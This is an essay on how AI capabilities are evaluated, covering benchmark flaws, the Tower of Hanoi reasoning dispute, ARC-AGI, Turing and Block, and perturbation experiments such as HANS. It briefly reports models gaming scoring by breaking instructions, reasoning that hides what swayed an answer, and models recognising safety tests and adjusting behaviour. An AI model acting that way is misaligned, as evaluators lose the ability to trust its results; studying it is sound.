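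Sometimes the program works as intended but the scoring rule is poor. The ImageNet contest let a system give five labels for each photograph and counted the answer as correct if one of them matched the official label. In a hypothetical example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a system shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for answering "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan." A system could also lose the point for a picture of a dog on a street if it gave five sensible labels and the official label was a sixth. About 20% of ImageNet's photographs may have more than one reasonable label.

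Scoring can also be too generous. In RE-Bench, which gives models small machine learning research projects, some solutions got good automatic scores but broke the instructions, and human reviewers marked them wrong. Fodor asks how often this happens on benchmarks where nobody checks the solutions by hand.

### Benchmarks at their ceiling

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, as essentially solved, with the best methods at about 99.87% accuracy. The test has 10,000 images, so a system with that score makes 13 mistakes. A system that scores 99.90% makes 10, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

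Errors in the official answers make the top of the scale even less informative. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score 98%, and a system can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the errors. Systems may also keep improving at the underlying task after their scores reach the test's ceiling.

### A disputed collapse

A model may score low for reasons other than a missing ability, as Firestone's distinction between performance and competence recognizes. One of the best-known disputes over what low scores show began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. To avoid contaminated mathematics tests and adjust the difficulty precisely, they used four puzzles and wrote programs to check every move.

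One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

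On easy puzzles, ordinary language models matched or outperformed the reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest both kinds scored zero. Near the point where they began to fail, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

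In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. The researchers had made a serious error by counting every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Lawsen wrote the reply largely with the help of the AI model Claude Opus, and The Decoder later reported that it was meant as a joke and contained many mistakes. But this objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles. They stood by their conclusion because most of the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

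Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, but one for 13 needs about 82,000. This would explain failures with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues also dropped those puzzles from the revised paper. But most models had already failed by 9 disks, where the moves take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models sometimes stop early, and quoted one model's output about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early doesn't fit the typical failure with 8 disks, in which the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another run of the Hanoi test in which no model's output was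 cut short.

A model might also have learned the method but occasionally make a mistake. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it will complete the 5-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the 8-disk puzzle in 8% and the 10-disk puzzle in about 0.003%. Its accuracy per move is the same for every puzzle size, even though a graph of completion rates looks like a collapse. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, calls it a classic blunder to overlook such mundane explanations in favour of a more exciting one.

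Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by setting one model's temperature to zero, and it still failed at 8 disks. This removes the randomness from the choice of tokens, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. The position of the errors is better evidence. One model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would produce that pattern only by luck.

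In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to struggle at around 8 disks. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allowed far fewer solutions. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

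Lawsen also asked several models to write a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. Nearly all the programs worked, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could produce the right method, but code for this puzzle is in many textbooks, so they may have memorised it. *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, takes the Apple results as strong evidence against language models, but it concedes that many people also fail with 8 disks. Few would conclude from those failures that those people can't reason.

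The scores show that several models from 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions without tools, but not whether the models lacked a general method or had one and applied it badly. Perturbation tests, which change one feature of a task at a time, are better suited to distinguishing between these explanations.

### Testing how quickly a system learns

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a more ambitious remedy, which was to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or programming.

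Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so memorising answers doesn't help. People need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry to solve them.

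For several years language models did very badly, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version. OpenAI had trained it on many of the public practice puzzles, as the rules allowed. This raises Cronbach and Meehl's question about coaching, which is whether the practice improved the model's general ability to learn new things or only its ability to solve coloured grids.

Chollet and colleagues have since released two harder versions. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. *The illusion of thinking* (Banks, 2026) reported in April that GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.5%, compared with 100% for people. GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures show how models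 performed in the spring of 2026, not at the end of the year.

The contrast is good evidence that success in olympiad mathematics did not carry over to these games. But ARC-AGI-3 scoring compares how many actions a player uses with how many people need. A model that completes a level inefficiently gets little credit, so the low scores don't mean that the models could do almost nothing. This scoring suits Chollet's definition of intelligence, but someone who cares only whether the model eventually succeeds would want a different score.

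### Fodor's argument and the results of 2026

In February 2025 Fodor used many of these problems to argue that benchmark scores are not a reliable sign of general cognitive ability. Developers aim for high scores, which makes the scores less informative, and few benchmark makers show that their tasks predict anything useful. Fodor also thought that new, harder benchmarks had not solved the problem. For example, FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems with numerical answers, and a model might find the right number through complicated but superficial rules of thumb.

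A model can guess the right answer on a test that checks only the final number, so it was reasonable to doubt that a high score showed mathematical ability. That doubt is much weaker in 2026. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems. A lucky guess can't explain a new proof that a computer has checked line by line.

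Results on longer and more realistic work, such as the Remote Labor Index and METR's tasks, also rose sharply after Fodor wrote. Contamination and shortcuts could inflate these results somewhat, but they can't easily explain how AI systems completed freelance projects at least as well as a professional. People who took rising scores in early 2025 as a sign that practical ability was growing were right, even if the scores were a poor guide to how much it grew.

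Fodor's point about generality has held up better. Models that can do research mathematics can also fail at simple games, and even the best system fails most of the index's freelance projects. A single number for "general ability" would hide this unevenness. However, some of Fodor's evidence of shallow understanding is dated because it came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.

Other evidence was weak from the start. In one experiment, models trained on text with the letters in reverse order predicted the results of neuroscience studies about as well as models trained on ordinary text. Fodor concludes that the models did not use the same features of the text as people do. But reversing the letters keeps all the information, so a model trained that way could have learned to read backwards.

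Fodor observed that human experts did about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and four times as well on the hardest. Language models scored about the same on both groups of questions. This suggests that the models answered differently from people. It doesn't show that their way was worse, and by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of the questions. To find out whether the models' way of answering is less reliable, an evaluator would have to test them on questions unlike those in GPQA.

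## Whether it matters how a system gets its answers

If a language model answers science questions as accurately as an expert, it may not matter that it reaches its answers differently. The mathematician Alan Turing took roughly this position in 1950, before any program could hold a conversation. Philosophers have objected ever since, often by imagining machines that give the right responses through the wrong kind of process.

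### Turing's oral examination

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question of whether machines can think. Settling what people mean by "think" seemed to require an opinion poll, which Turing considered absurd, so he replaced the question with the guessing game now called the Turing test. McCarthy later wanted to give the questioner in this game an adviser.

Because Turing's test judged machines by their behaviour, it was open to unfamiliar kinds of machine. Turing wanted to admit machines whose builders had used largely experimental methods and could not properly describe how the machines worked. He also expected that anyone who taught a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. This describes neural networks fairly well, and a test that required a known mechanism would have excluded them.

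Turing accepted that a machine might fail the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person, so failing proved little, even though passing was good evidence of thinking. In one of his sample exchanges, the player adds 34,957 to 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic errors on purpose, so someone who wants sums done correctly needs a different test. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a recent article in *Science* which argues that Turing's focus on human-like intelligence still has too much influence. It proposes judging a system instead by whether it suits a particular role, whether it helps the people who work with it and how it affects society.

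The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that, by that standard, a person could be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. He added that the same would be true of other people, but everyone politely assumes that other people think.

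Turing's other, more useful reply was that examiners already use oral questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a machine about a sonnet that compares someone to "a summer's day", and whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such a machine as "an easy contrivance", a phrase he took to cover things like a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

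Saying that a student learned something by rote is a claim about mechanism. An examiner tests that claim using only the student's behaviour, by asking questions the student could not have prepared for.

The same paper contains an example of how little behaviour can reveal. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Trying all 10^16 numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. Anyone who could read the program could work out any reply directly.

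### Block's stored conversations

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) imagines a recording that covers everything anyone might say. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could list all those in which one side always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

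The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. The machine can continue this way for an hour, whatever the judge types, without analysing any of the words.

Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they don't show that the person copying them can play chess.

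Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He did not require a machine to work like a person. If Martians wrote good articles and made good films, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours. To make his argument, he needed only one example of a process that produces sensible behaviour but doesn't count as intelligence.

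One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered that its behaviour might reveal this because a table written last year can't discuss this week's news. He answered that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years, since ignorance of the news is not stupidity. Turing's examiner would also fail to expose the machine, because the programmers would already have written down the exchange about Christmas.

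### One output, many mechanisms

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) uses Block's argument to criticize benchmarks. Let M(o) be the set of mechanisms that could have produced an output o. A test records o but not which of these mechanisms produced it. A model that solves a mathematics problem may have broken it into parts and applied a rule to each, recalled a similar problem from training, or exploited some accident of the wording. It may also have used a mixture of these that nobody has a good name for. Only some of these mechanisms would work on a new problem.

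In Konigsberg's view, better benchmarks can't fix this, because no evaluation that observes only inputs and outputs can identify the mechanism that connects them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, takes the same position. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since the explanation is another output. Konigsberg cites experiments in which a professor's suggested answer changed what a model chose, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion.

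Konigsberg also rejects Turing's comparison with other people. When someone reports being in pain, listeners also know that the speaker has a nervous system like theirs, grew up as they did and belongs to the same species. With a machine, the words are the only evidence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls it the "ascription fallacy" to conclude from a machine's human-level results that it produced them in a human way.

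The practical worry is that two systems with the same test score may perform differently on cases unlike those in the test. A diagnostic program that works out what symptoms mean in combination might recognise an illness in a patient whose combination of symptoms no doctor has recorded, while a program that matches patients to earlier cases could miss it.

### The parallel with behaviourism

Konigsberg compares AI evaluation to psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. In 1913 John Watson urged psychologists to study only observable behaviour, not mental states. The behaviourists who followed him ran careful, repeatable experiments but struggled to explain how people plan, solve problems or learn a language.

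In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and the children said there were two "wugs". They had never heard that plural, so they must have applied a rule to form it. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same block figure from different angles. Answers took about one second longer for every 60 degrees between the two views. We would expect this pattern if people rotated a mental image at a steady speed, but not if they compared lists of features.

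Konigsberg wants a similar change in AI, where behaviour would still count as evidence but would no longer be enough on its own, and proposes four steps. Researchers should stop treating "GPT-4 scores 86% on MMLU" as if it meant "GPT-4 understands language". They should collect evidence about process, for instance by examining a model's internals, altering its inputs or disabling components. They should develop theories of how each possible mechanism would behave, so that tests can tell them apart. And they should follow a system through training instead of testing it once at the end. Children who have learned to say "went" often say "goed" for a while after they discover the past-tense rule, and a temporary decline like this in a model could also be a sign that it is learning a rule.

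The advice about MMLU is the same advice Cronbach and Meehl gave psychologists in 1955, and researchers could follow it with existing methods. The advice about theories is harder to follow, as Konigsberg's own example shows. Konigsberg expects a system that reasons to do well on problems with a familiar structure but new content, and to struggle with problems that have a new structure but familiar content. A system that memorises is expected to do the opposite. But a system that had only memorised would have neither kind of problem in memory, so there is little reason to expect it to do well on either. For the most part, only the companies that train a system can follow it through training, because outsiders seldom see the intermediate versions.

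Konigsberg also overstates how firmly AI researchers excluded questions about process. McCarthy asked for mechanisms in 1984, and Cohen and Howe told researchers to ask why their programs worked. Researchers could ask such questions, but the field gave them little reward for answering them.

The history supports a slightly different lesson from Konigsberg's. Berko recorded what children said, and Shepard and Metzler recorded which answer people gave and how long it took. These psychologists learned about mental processes without examining anyone's brain, because they chose tasks on which different processes would produce different behaviour.

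### How large a table would have to be

Block's machine belongs to M(o) for every sensible conversation, but nobody could build it. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. But if 100 tokens make about 75 words, and English carries about 5 bits per word, some 10^113 plausible prompts remain, still far more than the number of atoms. A table with a trillion entries couldn't hold every prompt of three tokens, of which there are 125 trillion.

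Block put the number of conversations in an hour's test at about 10^1500, but he needed only a machine that was logically possible, because he was arguing about what the word "intelligence" means. He added that some part of the universe might contain infinitely divisible matter, in which case the tapes might fit in a space the size of a head.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) granted the logical point and asked how much a real test could establish. He first considered a judge who picks k conversations at random from all possible ones and passes a machine if it responds sensibly in more than 75% of them. If the machine can handle fewer than half of all conversations, its chance of passing is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. So a machine that passes a long test almost certainly has a general capacity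 to converse.

Whether a table could provide that capacity depends on how much the universe can store. Shieber generously assumed 10^200 bits, or about 2^670. At 5 bits per word, there are about that many different conversations of 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. A table for longer conversations would not fit in the universe. Shieber also cites a tighter limit from physics of about 10^120 bits, which shortens the conversation to about 80 words. This limit holds however finely matter divides, so it also rules out Block's tapes.

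Block's answer to arguments of this kind is that anyone who says intelligence requires sensible replies from a machine of limited size has added a condition about the machine's insides, and has therefore conceded Block's point. He is right, but the concession is tiny, because a judge can know that a machine is smaller than the universe without opening it.

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from size, arguing that a compact program could converse well only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason. Aaronson (2011), who describes this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, found it very interesting but declined to endorse it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the idea into a measure. A table with m entries of b bits each gets a score of log₂ m / (mb), which approaches zero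 as the table grows, however convincing its replies are.

A small system that handles a vast range of inputs must exploit regularities in them, but its size doesn't reveal which ones. It may use the rules of arithmetic, for example, or habits in how people write arithmetic questions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) separates the old question of whether a lookup table could understand language from the question of whether language models work like lookup tables. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) address the second question by starting from the hypothesis that a model only retrieves stored text and checking whether the evidence refutes it. They conclude that language models do more than this, since they can combine patterns into new text, although they can also reproduce long passages from their training data.

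The size argument therefore rules out a pure lookup table but not a mixture of memory, rules of thumb and general methods. Block himself suggested such a mixture, combining a modest table with tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it might do as well as an ordinary person who was bored with the test.

Shieber's argument also depends on how the judge chooses the questions. Benchmark items are not a random draw from everything people might ask, and people who only read a transcript can't tell whether the questions surprised the machine's builders. Shieber uses the term "cooked demo" for a conversation that the builders prepared for, and he advises people to ask the questions themselves. Even that can fail if the machine has outside help. His example is a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges find the conversation perfectly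 human because they are talking to each other.

### A fixed test or all behaviour

Konigsberg's main evidence that scores can mislead comes from experiments in which models with high scores did much worse once researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each problem. These experiments also record only inputs and outputs. Konigsberg counts them as evidence about process and says the researchers had moved beyond the behavioural framework. But the formal argument was supposed to apply to any evaluation that observes only inputs and outputs, so it should apply to these experiments too.

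The argument is sound for a single output and for any fixed list of outputs. If a system gives outputs o₁ to oₙ on n questions, the mechanisms still possible are those that would have given all n outputs, or M(o₁) ∩ M(o₂) ∩ … ∩ M(oₙ). Each new question can rule out some of these mechanisms. Suppose a program correctly answers that 7 apples at $3 each cost $21. Three simple mechanisms would give that answer, and two more questions can distinguish them.

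| Mechanism | 7 apples at $3 | 9 apples at $4 | 7 apples at $3, one of them free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what the buyer has to pay for | $21 | $36 | $18 |
| Recall the answer to a stored problem about apples | $21 | $21 | $21 |
| Multiply the number of apples by the price | $21 | $36 | $21 |

Asking a thousand times about 7 apples at $3 would not have helped. The other two questions work because someone guessed what the mechanisms might be and looked for cases where they would give different answers.

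Some mechanisms give the same output for every possible input, so asking questions can't distinguish them. Their speed might distinguish them, as it did for Shepard and Metzler. If no outside observation can distinguish them, knowing which one a system uses doesn't help a user predict what it will do. Block would still care which one it uses, because he wanted to know whether the machine deserved to be called intelligent.

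Mechanisms that differ only on untried inputs are a bigger problem. Evaluators can try almost none of the 10^470 prompts, and the one that matters may be something a user types next year. Even a long record of replies from Turing's Manchester program was no help in predicting the next one. Most useful systems are far more regular, but an evaluator also has to find out how regular they are.

The limit Konigsberg describes therefore applies strictly to fixed tests. For behaviour in general, it is a practical problem of finding the right questions among too many. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in a position paper on AI agents, think behavioural tests can do much more than they do now. They want researchers to build environments in which different decision strategies lead to different actions, and then infer an agent's strategy from its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety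 Research Priorities* (2026) lists behavioural experiments of this kind as an alternative to studying a model's internals, but notes reservations about both: it is unclear whether the experiments will become good enough to verify that a system is safe, and how far the newer ways of studying internals improve on simpler methods.

### Results that need no explanation

Konigsberg accepts that behaviour is enough to show whether a system performs reliably under the test conditions.

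One is the claim that a proof is correct. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Aaronson described two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released them on 23 November. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with 20 rows, both written out in full have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, products to add or subtract. Some methods can calculate the determinant of such a grid in only a few thousand steps, because the number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of rows. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications is this fast for the permanent, because the number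 of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. If each step follows, the theorem is true, whether the author reasoned its way to the proof or typed at random. This holds however large M(o) is. People still have to read the formal statement and check that it expresses the theorem they care about, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

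A correct proof doesn't show how often the system would succeed on other open problems, or on which ones. This matters less than in other fields, because a computer can check each new proof. A system that finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred is still useful if the checker rejects the other 99. A medical adviser who was right that rarely would do more harm than good, because patients have no comparable way to check the advice.

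Anyone can check a weather forecast a few days after it comes out. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and had predicted the storms' strength about as well.

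Forecasts like these avoid several of the problems with benchmarks. The answers can't have been in the training data, because the storms had not happened yet. The model's builders can't choose which storms form, and the forecasts are scored on where the storms went, which is what forecasters want to know. An emergency planner has good reason to use the better forecast even without knowing how the model produced it.

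The model's record is a weaker guide to a storm that behaves unlike earlier ones. An average Atlantic season has only about 14 named storms. Forecasters issue many forecasts for each, but successive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same errors, so a hundred of them provide far less evidence than a hundred independent tests. A good average could also hide poor forecasts for a rare kind of storm. Knowing what the model relies on could help forecasters recognise such a storm before the model fails on it, whereas the scores would show the weakness only afterwards.

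### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is the usual example of a field where people trust results when lives are at stake. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood. A randomised trial can test a drug without explaining how it works. Chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, so if there are enough patients and those on the drug do clearly better, the drug is the likely cause. If regulators had insisted on a full explanation, they would have kept an effective treatment from patients for more than half a century.

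The comparison with drug trials supports judging AI systems by results, provided the results come from comparable tests, but few benchmark scores meet that condition. A drug trial enrols people with the illness that doctors intend to treat and measures whether they get better, while a benchmark often measures something that only resembles the intended work. A tablet sold ten years after the trial still contains the same compound, but a company may replace an AI model within months, and the earlier results then describe a different product. A drug also cannot recognise that it is in a trial, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a model may pass a safety test because it has learned to recognise tests and adjust its behaviour.

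Doctors also know more about lithium than they learned from the trials. The kidneys remove it from the body, so anything that slows this down, such as dehydration or common painkillers like ibuprofen, can raise the amount in the blood to a poisonous level. A doctor who knows this can warn a patient about a combination that no trial included. Partial knowledge of a mechanism can therefore be useful even when the main effect is unexplained.

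Thalidomide is a harder case for both sides. Companies sold it from 1957 as a safe sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness, though nobody had tested it properly in pregnancy. It caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Scientists did not identify the protein through which it does this until 2010. Much earlier, in 1962, an ordinary experiment on pregnant rabbits had produced similar deformities in their young, but researchers ran it because the drug had already harmed so many children.

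## Inferring mechanism from controlled changes in behaviour

It took two more questions to find out how the program had worked out the right price for 7 apples. Those questions helped because the possible mechanisms gave different answers to them. Experimental psychologists have worked this way for over a century. They state rival accounts of how a person or animal succeeds at a task, find a change to one feature of the task for which the accounts predict different results, make only that change and compare the outcome with each prediction.

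Suppose two accounts of a system both predict that it will answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly. For questions with one feature changed, the first account still predicts 90%, but the second predicts 10%. A wrong answer to a changed question is nine times as likely under the second account as under the first, and five independent wrong answers in a row are 9^5, or about 59,000, times as likely.

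### Clever Hans and the rotated figures

Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped a hoof to answer questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk. Sceptics suspected its trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away. A 1904 study concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine.

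The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested a broader suspicion, that the horse was getting the answers from whoever asked the questions. A horse that can add should get a sum right even when the questioner doesn't know the answer, or when the horse can't see the questioner's face. Hans failed under both conditions. Pfungst concluded that people's faces changed slightly when the horse reached the right number of taps, and that this was its cue to stop. These changes seemed involuntary, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

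Removing the trainer had also been a controlled change, but it tested only whether the trainer was giving signals. An experiment like this can provide evidence against explanations people have thought of, but the right one may not be among them.

Reaction times can distinguish between explanations of behaviour when accuracy can't. In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, eight people judged whether the two drawings in each of 1,600 pairs showed the same block figure, and they took longer to answer the greater the angle between the two views. In half the pairs, one figure was a mirror image of the other, so people couldn't answer just by spotting a distinctive part.

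Some turns between views were like rotating the page, which keeps the picture's shape, while others turned the figure in depth, which changes its outline. If people had been rotating flat pictures in their minds, turns in depth should have been much harder. Response times rose with the angle of the turn at nearly the same rate for both, as they would if people were imagining a solid object.

### Sentences that share their words

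*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) applied the method to neural networks that determine whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by understanding who paid whom, or it could use the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The two strategies give different answers when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

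The researchers built a test called HANS from 30,000 sentence pairs of this kind. It covered the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower ones, one that accepts any unbroken string of words from the first sentence and one that accepts any complete clause from it. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

| | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
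|---|---|---|
| Predicted if the network uses meaning | near 100% | near 100% |
| Predicted if it guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted if it uses the shortcut | near 100% | near 0% |
| Observed in four networks | near 100% | under 10% in most cases |
| Observed in people recruited online | 75% | 77% |

BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI, the standard test for this task, but still failed on HANS. Its score near zero is more informative than 50% would have been, because confusion or random slips would have produced about as many right answers as wrong ones. Instead, the networks were wrong in a consistent direction. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their mistakes did not follow the shortcut.

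MNLI's training examples did little to discourage the word-overlap shortcut, since 2,158 pairs fitted it and only 261 contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples resembling HANS, most of the networks did very well on the test. But the extra training may have replaced one shortcut with another. When some sentence types were left out of it, BERT often failed on those types. For instance, it scored 0% on passive sentences where the correct answer was yes, probably because it had now seen many passive sentences where the answer was no.

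Earlier tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so its failure on HANS means that it didn't use information about who did what to whom, not that it lacked this information. *UNMASK* (2026) reran the experiment with BERT and again found high accuracy on MNLI (84.6%) and very low accuracy (about 9.5%) on word-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. This confirms the earlier result, but BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards.

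### Irrelevant details and unfamiliar names

In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues at Google tried a similar change on arithmetic. They added irrelevant sentences to school problems, such as a remark about someone else's rent in a question about a bank balance, and accuracy fell. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the extra details look more relevant. In one of their problems, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 66 percentage points for one small model and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview.

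The models may have made these mistakes by matching phrases to operations, so that "but five of them" led to a subtraction. Or they may have treated every number as important because school problems seldom mention one for no reason. Shi's team found that accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. This favours the second explanation for at least some of the errors, because the instruction adds nothing about how to do the arithmetic. Companies have since replaced all these models.

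More recently, Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, used yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that supply the probabilities needed to work out the answer. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with symbols such as X₁ and X₂ and left the numbers unchanged. A model that calculates the answer from the probabilities should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on knowing that smoking causes cancer should do worse with the symbols.

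Five small models averaged 61.8% with the real words and 54.2% with the symbols on questions about what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Larger Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models released in 2025 and 2026 lost between 5.0 and 9.8 points, about as much as models from 2024. The small models lost 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on smoking but gained almost 9 on water, which fits the idea that the models were using familiar facts. Switching to symbols made almost no difference when the original question used made-up words, so the symbols themselves probably did not cause the drop.

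Yu and Zhou conclude more broadly that the models show little evidence of reasoning about causes once the familiar words are gone. The results above come from models that had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, which is not how people normally use them. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gap remained, but more of the answers were unusable than with the other prompts, so the evidence is weaker for models that reason before they answer. Yu and Zhou also treat the lack of any loss on simpler questions, about correlations, as a sign that symbols don't make every question harder. But the small models scored only 51% on those questions with the real words, barely better than guessing, so they had almost no accuracy to lose.

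The losses were much larger on two other tests, 18 and 30 points for the bigger models, but the researchers had replaced every noun in those tests. Someone who reads that X₁ fell onto X₂ can't tell whether a glass fell onto concrete or a pillow fell onto a bed. A perturbation test is informative only if a system with the right method could still succeed after the change.

### Right answers from unintended rules

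Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn from scientists who study babies and animals, and offers six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines. They should doubt their own hypotheses as well as other people's, and run control experiments to test alternative explanations. They should vary the test items and be curious about mechanisms. They should also ask whether an unrelated demand of the task is hiding an ability, study failures, and publish negative results.

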